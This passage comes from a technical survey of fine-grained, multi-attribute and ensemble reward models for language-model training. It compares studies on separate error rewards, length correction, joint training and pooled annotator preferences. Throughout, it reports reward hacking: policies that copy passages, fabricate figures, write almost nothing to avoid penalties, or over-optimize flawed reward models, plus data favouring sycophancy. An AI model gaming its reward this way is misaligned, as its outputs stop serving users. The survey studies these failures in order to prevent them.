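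| Separate rewards, relevance weight 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards, relevance weight 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 |
| Separate rewards, relevance weight 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 |

At the standard weights, the separate rewards beat the single preference reward on all three measures. These scores come from the reward models used in training, so human judgments are better evidence. On 200 test questions, annotators found clear gains on the criteria that the separate rewards targeted. The model trained with separate rewards made fewer errors of relevance and fact, and annotators judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Their overall preferences were much closer, with 61 wins, 49 losses and 90 ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about three times in ten.

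Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the average answer by about a third and made it more relevant, but also less complete and less factual. The longer answers stayed accurate because they copied more from the passages. A developer can therefore choose a style by setting the weights, though each setting here required a new training run.

Removing a reward let the model exploit the remaining ones. Without the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer and the completeness score nearly tripled, because the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality reward, the model tended to answer directly and make things up. When asked what it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship Costa Concordia, it answered \$2 billion, which in the passage was the cost of the whole disaster. These results show that the total reward needs all three criteria, but not that the criteria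 must stay separate, since an overall judgment that weighed all three properly would also penalize copying.

### Is it the frequency or the sorting?

The question-answering experiment changed how often rewards were given, separated them by error type, and changed what the annotators were asked. Wu and colleagues did not run a simple control that kept the three reward models but gave their weighted total at the end of the answer. Any advantage over the preference reward that remained in that control could not have come from frequency.

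Their closest test of type alone compares two reward models. The completeness model and the preference model both score a whole answer, and both learned from pairs of answers. The completeness model picked the better answer of a pair 70.9% of the time, and the preference model 57.2%. The researchers take this as a sign that a specific question is easier to judge than overall quality. That is plausible, but each model was tested on its own kind of label. The completeness labels came from an automatic comparison with corrected answers, so they may be more consistent than people's choices. The test also did not include training a policy.

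*FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024), a follow-up on image descriptions, trained a vision-language model with separate rewards for invented objects, wrong attributes and wrong relationships, given after each part of a sentence. On one benchmark, 36% of the model's responses contained a hallucination (a statement that the image does not support), compared with 60% when a single conventional reward model replaced the three separate ones. This comparison has the same confound, because the replacement removed both the separate error types and the frequent rewards.

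Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, come much closer to separating the influences. They had one language model, Llama-3-70B, judge summaries in different ways, and trained a smaller model on 92,000 pairs each time. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better text in a pair relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. The results are averages of faithfulness, completeness and conciseness.

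| Judgments used to choose the pairs | Automated evaluation | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0.632 | 0.774 |
| One overall score | 0.662 | 0.820 |
| Three scores for the whole summary | 0.662 | 0.819 |
| Three scores from checks of each sentence and key fact | 0.735 | 0.879 |

Splitting the overall score into three did not improve the trained model, but checking the summary piece by piece helped considerably. The gain cannot come from more frequent rewards, because DPO saw only pairs of whole summaries, chosen by the average of the three scores. Instead, checking piece by piece produced better pairs. With whole-summary scores, the judge had mostly rejected summaries from older, weaker systems, so the model could learn little from the pairs about telling good summaries apart.

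Another experiment by Song and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It used the detailed checks but chose each model's training pairs by a single criterion. Training on faithfulness alone gave the same automated average as training on all three criteria, 0.735, and training on conciseness alone gave 0.754. The model trained only on faithfulness also became much more concise, even though its pairs were not chosen for conciseness. But the model trained only on conciseness covered fewer of the key facts than before, 49% instead of 58%. Training on all three criteria gave a better balance but did not raise the average.

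### One preference model per principle

Marcus Williams obtained a more favourable result for sorting alone. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of responses on 12 principles, including factuality, toxicity and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily). Williams trained a preference model for each principle and combined their scores into one reward for the whole response, so the frequency of rewards was not a factor.

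The combined models predicted human preferences better than a single preference model did. A set based on GPT-2-medium was slightly more accurate than a single model based on Llama-2-7B, which has about 20 times as many parameters. In over 4,200 comparisons by crowdworkers, a Llama-2-7B policy trained with the separate models won by a large margin. In GPT-4-Turbo's evaluations of policies of several sizes, the advantage was largest for GPT-2-medium and shrank as the models grew. Williams therefore warns that the method may help less at the scale of the most advanced systems.

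Williams tried combining the scores with a weighted sum, the lowest score, a softened version of the lowest score, an average with a penalty for disagreement, a lower quantile, the median and a geometric mean. In training GPT-2-medium, all of these methods beat the single model, and the differences between them were no larger than noise. The benefit must have come earlier, when the preference models learned from the judgments.

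Sorting likely helped here, when it did nothing for the summaries, partly because the baseline was different. The single preference model learned from comparisons that each applied one broad principle from a list, so its labels mixed several standards without recording which one applied. Song and colleagues, by contrast, asked for the same kind of overall score every time. Sorting may help most when a single label would be inconsistent. Averaging several models can help even if they all judge the same thing, so Williams also trained 12 ordinary preference models as a control, but describes the policy comparisons only as wins over a single model.

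The separate models exposed a fault in the data. When Williams fitted the weights to human choices, the reward for avoiding sycophancy received a negative weight, meaning that people had tended to prefer the more sycophantic response. A developer could remove that influence without collecting new feedback, though the combined reward would then match the flawed choices slightly less well. *LEMUR* (2026) extends the idea from principles to people. It uses a separate reward model for each teacher and a set of policies that balance the teachers' goals differently.

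### When finer feedback made a worse reward model

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, found that separating feedback into attributes can also do harm. They used about 5,000 computer-generated images that people had rated for satisfaction. A coarse reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. A finer one first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted, photorealistic or faithful to the objects in the prompt. It then predicted the rating from a weighted sum of those attributes. Other AI models supplied the attribute labels.

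The coarse model predicted ratings of new images better. In a second test, people compared images picked by each reward model. They preferred the coarse model's choice 25.6% of the time and the finer model's 24.9%, and were unsure the rest of the time, so the difference in accuracy had little visible effect.

To find out what had gone wrong, Collins and colleagues replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule based on three known attributes. A model trained on those three now beat the coarse model, and adding irrelevant attributes changed little. A model trained only on the wrong attributes did far worse. The finer model receives only an image's attribute scores, so it misses anything people care about that isn't on the list. With real ratings, nobody knew which attributes belonged on that list. The AI labels may also have differed from human perception, and a weighted sum may have been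 too simple to combine them well.

This helps explain the question-answering results. Wu and colleagues chose three error types, trained on them and then measured the same three, much as in the artificial test where the right attributes were known. When people judged overall quality and could weigh anything they liked, the advantage of separate rewards nearly disappeared.

### Locating errors without sorting them

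Much of the later work still gives frequent rewards but no longer separates them by error type. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) learns sentence scores from ordinary preferences between whole responses. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) scores individual tokens, also using only outcome labels. Neither method needs annotators to mark errors. *BALTO* (2026) still describes token-level rewards for hallucinations as underexplored.

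People can also mark errors in little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted what they disliked in a response and gave reasons, which took 9% longer than just choosing between two responses. The model then rewrote the disliked parts one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. In human comparisons, the trained model reached an Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses) of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained on ordinary choices.

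Most of that gain did not depend on isolating each error during training. Training on pairs of the original response and the full rewrite scored 1612, and training on single-step edits, with no more pairs than the other methods, scored 1620. The differences among these versions were not statistically significant. Annotators showed negligible agreement on exactly what to highlight, so their marks would have made poor labels for a reward model at that level of detail, but the marks were still useful as instructions for rewriting.

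A reward can also be finer by distinguishing a nearly correct answer from a thoroughly wrong one. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026) compares a detailed factuality reward with one that gives 1 to an answer without factual errors and 0 to any other. The detailed reward made Qwen3-8B more faithful to its sources and training more stable. Of the errors that remained, 55% were omitted dates or periods. A separate reward targeting these omissions might reduce them, but the comparison did not include one.

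Models can also hack detailed rewards. *ESREAL* (2024) penalizes different types of hallucination in image descriptions separately, at the tokens where they occur. Removing the penalty for one type made that type more common, which supports separating errors by type. But when the researchers removed the reward for the description as a whole, the model learned to avoid penalties by writing almost nothing. Wu and colleagues' formula has the opposite risk. It gives points for every acceptable segment, so a model can offset a false statement by adding true ones.

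*Beyond Saying Less* (2026) tests rules meant to prevent both. Its reward for image descriptions prevents valid claims from canceling a hallucination in the same part of the text, gives less credit for repeated claims, and penalizes segments that mention nothing checkable. Relaxing each rule in turn, with the same annotations and training settings, always made at least one measure worse, and the full set of rules had the best overall score. How scores are combined can therefore matter, despite the ties that Williams found. Williams's rules combined judgments of a whole response, whereas here the model could change its total by adding segments.

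## Reward models that score several attributes

Wu and colleagues used a separate reward model for each of three kinds of error, but a single reward model can also produce several scores, such as one for correctness and one for verbosity, from the same internal representation of an answer. The methods below still train the policy on one number, so separate scores can help only by changing what the reward model learns or by letting a developer find and remove a faulty part of the score.

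### One output or several

To build a standard reward model, developers take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that gives a single score. Given pairs in which people chose answer $y_c$ over answer $y_r$, training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big],$$

which is 0.69 for a pair with equal scores and 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher. Only the difference counts, so the loss does not determine how high either score should be.

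A multi-attribute reward model gives $K$ scores and learns from ratings of single answers. If $s$ is the list of $K$ ratings for an answer and $R(x,y)$ the list of predictions, training minimizes the squared error,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| R(x,y) - s \big\|^2 .$$

HelpSteer2 contains about 20,000 answers that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. These ratings separate the reasons for a judgment and also record its strength. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3 when only the preferred answer is recorded. Experiments that add attribute ratings to a reward model usually add both kinds of information at once, so any benefit may not come from separating the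 attributes.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

To build ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues froze a Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama-3 8B and fitted a layer with 19 outputs to ratings from eight datasets. The model also needs a rule for combining the 19 scores. They considered fixed weights too rigid, because safety matters much more when a prompt invites a dangerous answer than when it asks for help with algebra.

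They therefore added a gating network, a small neural network that reads the representation of the prompt $x$ and gives each attribute a weight $g_i(x)$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y),$$

where $r'_i$ is a corrected version of attribute score $i$. The gating network learned from ten datasets of human and AI choices, using the Bradley–Terry loss, while everything else stayed frozen. Since the weights depend only on the prompt, they are fixed within each of GRPO's groups, and keeping the scores separate still makes no difference to the update.

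The correction was necessary because most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity. With no negative weights available, any combination of them would have favoured long answers. Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others,

$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}},$$

and chose $\lambda_i$ so that the result had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

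On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it was built on and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Compared with the Bradley–Terry model, ArmoRM improved most on reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3) and difficult chat questions (from 65.1 to 76.8), and did slightly worse on ordinary chat. The added layers were also trained on 18 more datasets, so the comparison does not show how much the attributes contributed. The researchers did not train a policy on the scores.

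A more recent design, *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026), drops the gating network and takes the plain average of five attribute scores. Because each attribute contributes one fifth of its score to the total, it is easy to trace why an answer scored well.

### Giving length its own output and discarding it

ArmoRM's correction removes the correlation with verbosity only on the reference data. Once a policy produces different answers, the relation between score and length can change. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) raise this problem for length penalties and try to solve it inside the reward model.

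Their model has two outputs, $r^Q$ for quality and $r^L$ for length. The sum of the two has to predict people's choices under the Bradley–Terry loss. A further term in the loss is

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L),$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\rho$ is the correlation within a training batch. This term is lowest when $r^L$ follows length perfectly and $r^Q$ doesn't follow it at all. Another term pushes the two outputs to use perpendicular directions in the shared representation. When the reward model is finished, the developers discard $r^L$ and train the policy on $r^Q$ alone. The length output is useful during training because it can account for the choices that people made on the basis of length, which the quality output would otherwise have to explain.

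People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The rank correlation between reward and length was 0.01 for ODIN, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model, and ODIN's accuracy was only slightly lower (69.2% versus 70.1%). But ODIN still did worse than guessing on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, with 45.4% accuracy versus the ordinary model's 39.3%. Where people preferred the longer answer, its accuracy was 82.4%, versus 86.8% for the ordinary model. The correlation covers answers to many different prompts, so it can be near zero even if the model tends to prefer the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

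The trained policies did benefit. GPT-4, which judged the answers, also tends to favour long ones, so Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal average length. Those trained with ODIN won at every length from 210 tokens up, under two reinforcement-learning algorithms, even though the ordinary reward model was given extra tuning, length penalties and limits on extreme rewards. Eight students compared answers to 60 prompts at each of three lengths and preferred ODIN's at all three.

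This is the clearest case so far of a fix that depends on knowing which component raised the score. It worked because the developers already suspected length and could measure it by counting tokens. It would be harder to train a separate output for a trait like a misleadingly confident tone.

### Training both kinds of output together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, try to reduce reliance on surface cues without naming each cue in advance. Their reward model, SMORM, computes one representation $f_\theta(x,y)$ of a prompt and answer. A preference output with weights $w_S$ and several attribute outputs with weights $w_M$ both read from it. Training minimizes the two losses together:

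$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top (f_\theta(x,y_c) - f_\theta(x,y_r))\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\,\big\|w_M^\top f_\theta(x,y) - s\big\|^2 .$$

The preference choices and the attribute ratings can come from different datasets. A developer can score answers with the preference output alone, with the mean of the attribute outputs, or with the average of both. The first option is the most relevant to this question because the attribute outputs are not used to train the policy, so learning to predict them can help only through the representation they share with the preference output.

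Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in most pairs. A Bradley–Terry model can then predict most preferences from length, so training puts little pressure on it to represent factual errors. A model that also predicts correctness ratings has to distinguish correctness from length, because some of the rated answers will be long and wrong and others short and right. Its preference output can use that distinction, but can also still rely on length if length predicts the choices. If raters gave nearly all long answers high marks for correctness, correctness and length would be as hard to tell apart as the coin and the end of the level in the video game.

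#### The theoretical claim

Zhang and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first gives a lower bound on the average attribute score:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y) \;\ge\; c\, r_S(x,y) - \varepsilon .$$

Here $r_S$ is the preference score, and $c$ is larger when the attribute ratings tend to rise with preference. The error $\varepsilon$ grows with the part of the attribute scores that is unrelated to preference. The theorem assumes that the representation is bounded and varied enough, and that the attributes, taken together, do not tend to fall as preference rises. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a high preference score guarantees reasonably high attribute scores, which would explain why the preference output works about as well alone as it does combined with the attribute outputs.

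The guarantee is weak unless $\varepsilon$ is small. With $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, an answer with a preference score of 4 has an average attribute score of at least 0, and an answer with a preference score of 2 has an average of at least −1, so the second answer could still have the higher average. The proof also replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error, on the grounds that both losses lead to the same direction for $w_S$, which is not true in general. Most importantly, the proof treats the representation as fixed and solves for the two kinds of output separately. The bound would also hold for outputs fitted one after the other, so it cannot explain a benefit from joint training.

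The second theorem does address joint training. It uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine a model's parameters. Ratings that depend on the same parameters as the choices add information about those parameters, so the estimates become more precise and the expected error falls. The argument is reasonable if both tasks depend on the same parameters. But it applies to any related labels, including a second overall rating, so it doesn't show a benefit specific to separate attributes.

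#### Tests on unfamiliar prompts

The main experiment used Gemma 2B, a small language model, for both the reward model and the policy. The choices came from a dataset of 80,000 pairs, and the researchers kept only the HelpSteer2 ratings for answers that also appeared in that dataset. SMORM therefore had more labels than the ordinary reward model but no additional text. The prompts for training the policy came from a different collection, Unified-Feedback. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback served as the "gold" measure of quality in place of human judges.

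The researchers used the reward models to train policies on 20,000 prompts with Proximal Policy Optimization. They also used them for best-of-$n$ selection, in which the original model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. They raised $n$ from 1 to 405, and a larger $n$ gives the reward model more chances to pick an answer that it overrates.

In the paper's gold-score curves, ODIN's score fell during policy training, which suggests that removing length alone left other cues to exploit. GRM, which also trains the reward model to generate text so that its representation stays general, raised the gold score in policy training but lowered it in best-of-$n$ as $n$ grew. SMORM's score rose steadily in both tests and ended above all the others, whether or not the attribute outputs contributed to the reward.

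One baseline, which helps to explain this result, used the same two kinds of labels as SMORM but trained a preference model and an attribute model separately and averaged their scores. It did better than ODIN and GRM, but in best-of-$n$ it scored below the ordinary preference model because the attribute model was so weak. Adding attribute scores to the total was therefore less useful than using the ratings to shape the representation. The experiment did not include a version with one extra output trained on the average of the five ratings, so we cannot tell whether SMORM needed separate attributes or just numerical ratings.

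Reward hacking also decreased when the reward models used a stronger model, Mistral 7B. Neither the ordinary reward model nor GRM clearly showed it on the unfamiliar prompts, although SMORM still had the highest gold scores.

Zhang and colleagues give exact figures for a related test of how often a reward model agrees with the recorded preference. Here the models learned from 400,000 pairs in Unified-Feedback, and SMORM also learned from HelpSteer2. The last two columns show results on datasets from other sources.

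| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single output | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM | 73.8 | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| SMORM, preference output only | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |

SMORM's advantage over the single output was larger on HHH-Alignment than on familiar data, but smaller on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, it gained 4.1 points on familiar data, 7.1 on HHH-Alignment and 3.9 on MT-Bench. SMORM was trained on additional text in this test, which may explain some of the difference.

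In another comparison, the researchers trained policies and had GPT-4o judge their answers to 500 prompts. The policy trained with SMORM won 75.7% of comparisons against the ordinary reward model's policy and lost 23.8%. Against GRM's policy, it won 69.5% and lost 30.1%. These reward models were trained on choices from the same collection as the prompts, so the figures don't measure performance on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers also told GPT-4o to reward detail, which could favour a policy that had learned to write at length.

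Zhang and colleagues used SMORM's attribute outputs to score the policies from the main experiment and see what had gone wrong with the ordinary reward model. Under the ordinary reward, scores for complexity and verbosity rose, but those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. Under SMORM, all five rose. The breakdown for the ordinary reward is useful because a single score could not have shown which attributes got worse. The SMORM result is less convincing because the attribute outputs share a representation with the reward that trained the policy.

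Joint training also improved the attribute outputs. With Mistral 7B, attribute outputs trained on HelpSteer2 alone scored 66.0 on RewardBench, and adding 40,000 ordinary choices raised the score to 79.9. This may be the more practical benefit, because choices are much cheaper to collect than careful ratings.

### Several judgments of the same thing

An ensemble of reward models also gives several scores for each answer, but all its members score the same quality, so if their scores differ, at least one is wrong. A high correctness score and a low brevity score can both be accurate, because an answer can be correct but long.

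Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

$$R = \frac{1}{5}\sum_i R_i - \lambda\,\text{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_5).$$

A larger gold model provided both the training preferences and the final evaluation. In best-of-$n$ selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over single reward models, and by about 75% when the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs. With these labels, taking the mean still led to over-optimization, while the two more cautious rules did not. In policy training, the cautious rules prevented over-optimization only when combined with a small penalty for drifting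 from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, and that larger penalty noticeably reduced performance.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion using real human preferences. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model and made several reward models from each. Reward models with different pretraining disagreed more on new kinds of output, so they made better ensembles. In best-of-$n$ selection for summaries, as judged by a larger reward model, an ensemble with varied pretraining beat the original model's output 90% of the time. An ensemble with shared pretraining won 87.3% of the time, and a single reward model won 85.3%.

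Both kinds of ensemble still failed when all their members made the same mistake. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were in list format, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the source. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that members tend to disagree about borderline cases similar to their training data, but can all extrapolate wrongly in the same way when outputs are far from that data.

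The gold model probably also contributes to the difference between the two studies. When a gold model supplies both the labels and the final score, any bias it has counts as correct, so a policy that exploits the bias appears to improve.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) have since proved a general result about averaging reward models in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. Suppose a developer draws $n$ reward models at random from a training process and trains the best possible policy on their mean. As $n$ grows, the policy's true quality approaches that of a policy trained on the average reward of the whole process, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The ensemble removes reward hacking in the limit if that average equals the true reward, but if all the models share a bias, adding more of them only brings the policy closer to the biased target.

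The same paper gives a reason to expect numerical ratings to help. The damage from reward errors can grow exponentially with their size, and a Bradley–Terry model can fit every choice perfectly while its scores are far from the true ones. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore suggest recording how strong each preference is. Attribute ratings do this, and they can also supply information missing from the choices, which no number of reward models trained on those choices could recover. In the table above, SMORM clearly beat the ensemble of three on HHH-Alignment, though not on MT-Bench. But attribute ratings can share errors too, especially if the same people or AI model produced all of them.

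### What an attribute output measures

Each output is named after the quality that raters were asked to judge, but it may not measure that quality. ArmoRM's correction for verbosity already showed that scores with different names can overlap heavily.

Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test using RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models. In its easy pairs, the better answer is detailed and the worse one is brief, while in its hard pairs this is reversed. If an output measures verbosity, the better answer's score minus the worse one's should be positive in the easy pairs and negative in the hard ones. For a model trained only on HelpSteer2, the average difference was 0.05 in both, so its verbosity output hardly distinguished long answers from short ones. After joint training with ordinary choices, the averages were −0.30 for the easy pairs and 0.33 for the hard ones. The output now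 gave detailed answers lower verbosity scores than brief ones on average, even though the attribute scores as a whole had become better at picking the preferred answer.

Some attributes are also less reliable than others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had Llama-3 70B rate answers on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and checked how often each rule favoured the answer that people had preferred. Rules with widely spread ratings did worse. The researchers measured the spread by entropy, which is highest when every rating is equally common. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. They then gave each rule the weight

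$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 2,$$

where $H_k$ is the entropy of its ratings. A rule with an entropy of 1 thus gets about 2.7 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 3.

On the safety part of RewardBench, this weighting scored 88.5, compared with 85.5 for equal weights and 86.0 for a gating network like ArmoRM's. A Bradley–Terry model with the same starting weights scored 82.7, but it learned from choices rather than the AI ratings, so its lower score may not be due only to having one output instead of ten. Nearly all of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tests, which uses questions a model should refuse to answer.

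Weighting by entropy is risky outside these ten rules. A rule that gives almost every answer the same rating has an entropy near zero and would receive the largest weight, although it barely separates good answers from bad. The proof in *ENCORE* covers rules that fail to favour better answers, which is different from having spread-out ratings. Agreement with people's overall choices also doesn't show that a rule measures the attribute it is named for. For example, a privacy rule could predict those choices well by responding to polite refusals.

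Some experiments deliberately use rewards that measure something simpler than their names suggest. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) uses a "helpfulness" reward equal to the number of words divided by 150, capped at 1. Its "harmlessness" reward comes from a classifier that detects toxic language, so a polite answer to a dangerous request can pass. On one dataset, the harmlessness score was already 0.999 before training, which left almost no room to measure improvement. The paper uses simple rules to avoid the errors of learned judges, but a conflict between "helpfulness" and "conciseness" in such an experiment is mostly a conflict over length.

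*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compared a system's labels with a human panel's judgments, one attribute at a time. The system classifies prompts by attribute and then applies rules to decide which answer is safer. Agreement varied by attribute, with substantial disagreement about whether a prompt asked for actionable steps and how it framed its request for knowledge. These two attributes were especially important because they determined which rules applied. The system recorded every label, so anyone could reproduce its decisions, but a wrong label for a prompt would affect the comparison of all the answers to it. Human reviewers did not check the labels for the answers.

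Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, tried to screen out doubtful labels before training. They had an AI model turn people's written comments into yes-or-no judgments on named principles, such as clarity or accuracy. They kept a judgment only if every other annotator of the same answer had raised a similar principle, which left about 100,000 of 1.2 million. Three volunteers then checked a sample of 126 extracted judgments against the original comments. The majority agreed with the extraction in 88.9% of cases, although the volunteers agreed only moderately with one another. A label that matched its comment could still be wrong, because the annotator may have misjudged the answer.

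## Telling the reward model who gave the feedback

A reward model with separate outputs for correctness and verbosity still does not distinguish between raters. Developers usually pool judgments from many people, who may have followed different instructions, and train the reward model without any record of who made each judgment. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information "hidden context", which they define as anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model.

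### What pooled judgments add up to

Let $u(a,z)$ be the utility of answer $a$ to an annotator with hidden context $z$, and suppose every annotator always picks the answer with the higher utility. A reward model that never receives $z$ can learn only $p(a,b)$, the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, given unlimited comparisons of every pair, ranks the answers by their Borda count,

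$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers. The name comes from an election method in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below. For a reward model, the Borda count is the chance that a random annotator prefers the answer to a random alternative.

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators slightly prefer answer A, while the other 40 strongly prefer answer B.

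| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Utility to 60 annotators | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to 40 annotators | 0 | 10 |
| Average utility | 0.6 | 4 |
| Share of comparisons won | 60% | 40% |

The reward model scores A about 0.4 points above B, so training favours A, although B has the higher average utility. Raising the minority's utility from 10 to 1,000 would not change this. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot with the same problem. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

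Average utility isn't always the better target, since it gives a few people with extreme preferences a lot of influence. It also produces the same ranking as the Borda count in some cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. And if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the Borda count ranks that answer higher too. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) applies the Borda result to crowds whose members differ in taste but share an aversion to unsafe behaviour. Source labels therefore matter more for contested judgments than for standards that everyone shares.

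With more than two answers, the Borda count favours compromises over polarizing answers, according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries (utility 4, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium. Medium summaries have the highest Borda count, even though their average utility is 1, compared with 1.33 for both long and short summaries.

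The result also depends on which answers the developer happened to include. In another of their examples, raising a third answer's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, and more data would not prevent this. Shirali and colleagues tested how common the problem is using preferences estimated from 1,519 survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136.

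Hidden context can be the question rather than the person, as in an example from *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025). In that example, the way of answering with the highest total utility is never the best on any single question, and the Borda count selects a different one.

### What a source label adds

Source labels let a developer see that the disagreement between the 60 and the 40 has a pattern. The developer can fit a reward model to each group, find out whether the groups differ in expertise or circumstances, and decide how much weight to give each.

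The labels do not show how strongly anyone feels. Suppose the intensities were reversed, so that A was worth 10 to the majority and B only 1 to the minority. Each person would still make the same choice, so the attributed labels would not change, but average utility would now favour A by 6 to 0.4.

When people sometimes choose the answer they like less, their choices reveal more about how strong their preferences are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a utility gap of 1 picks their preferred answer 73% of the time, and someone with a gap of 10 almost always does. A would then win only 44% of the pooled comparisons, so B would rank first even in anonymous data. But if the majority's gap were 3 instead of 1, A would win 57%, although B would still have the higher average utility, by 4 to 1.8. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any continuous model of how people choose, no method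 can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons.

Inconsistency becomes useful when a developer knows which judgments came from the same person. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many times each person must compare the same two models on the same task. If $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility that matters, the number grows like $\log(1/\Delta)$, so halving $\Delta$ adds only a fixed number of repeats. A simple method that estimates each person's utilities and averages them needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repeats, because its estimates are biased. The researchers remove most of the bias with a different estimate. If one model wins $W$ of $d$ comparisons, they use

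$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big(H_W - H_{d-W}\big), \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k,$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose.

The mathematics is encouraging, but it assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1. In the example above, an annotator with a gap of 10 would choose the less preferred answer about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a few repeats could not distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 20. It also assumes that repeats are independent, but a person who sees the same pair twice may remember their first answer. Existing data also rarely contain enough repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users.

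A partial correction needs only two judgments from each person. For two answers, let $\Delta_u$ be the difference in utility to person $u$ and $\bar\Delta$ its average. Shirali and colleagues approximate the share of people who prefer the first answer as

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\text{Var}_u(\Delta_u).$$

Ordinary training uses only the first term, as if everyone had the average preference. The second term requires an estimate of how much people differ, which developers can get from linked pairs of judgments but not from unlinked ones. The label can be an arbitrary number, since it only has to show that two judgments share a source.

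Other signals can replace a label. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates average utility from people's choices and how long each one took, without knowing who made them. The method relies on people deciding faster when they feel more strongly.

### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

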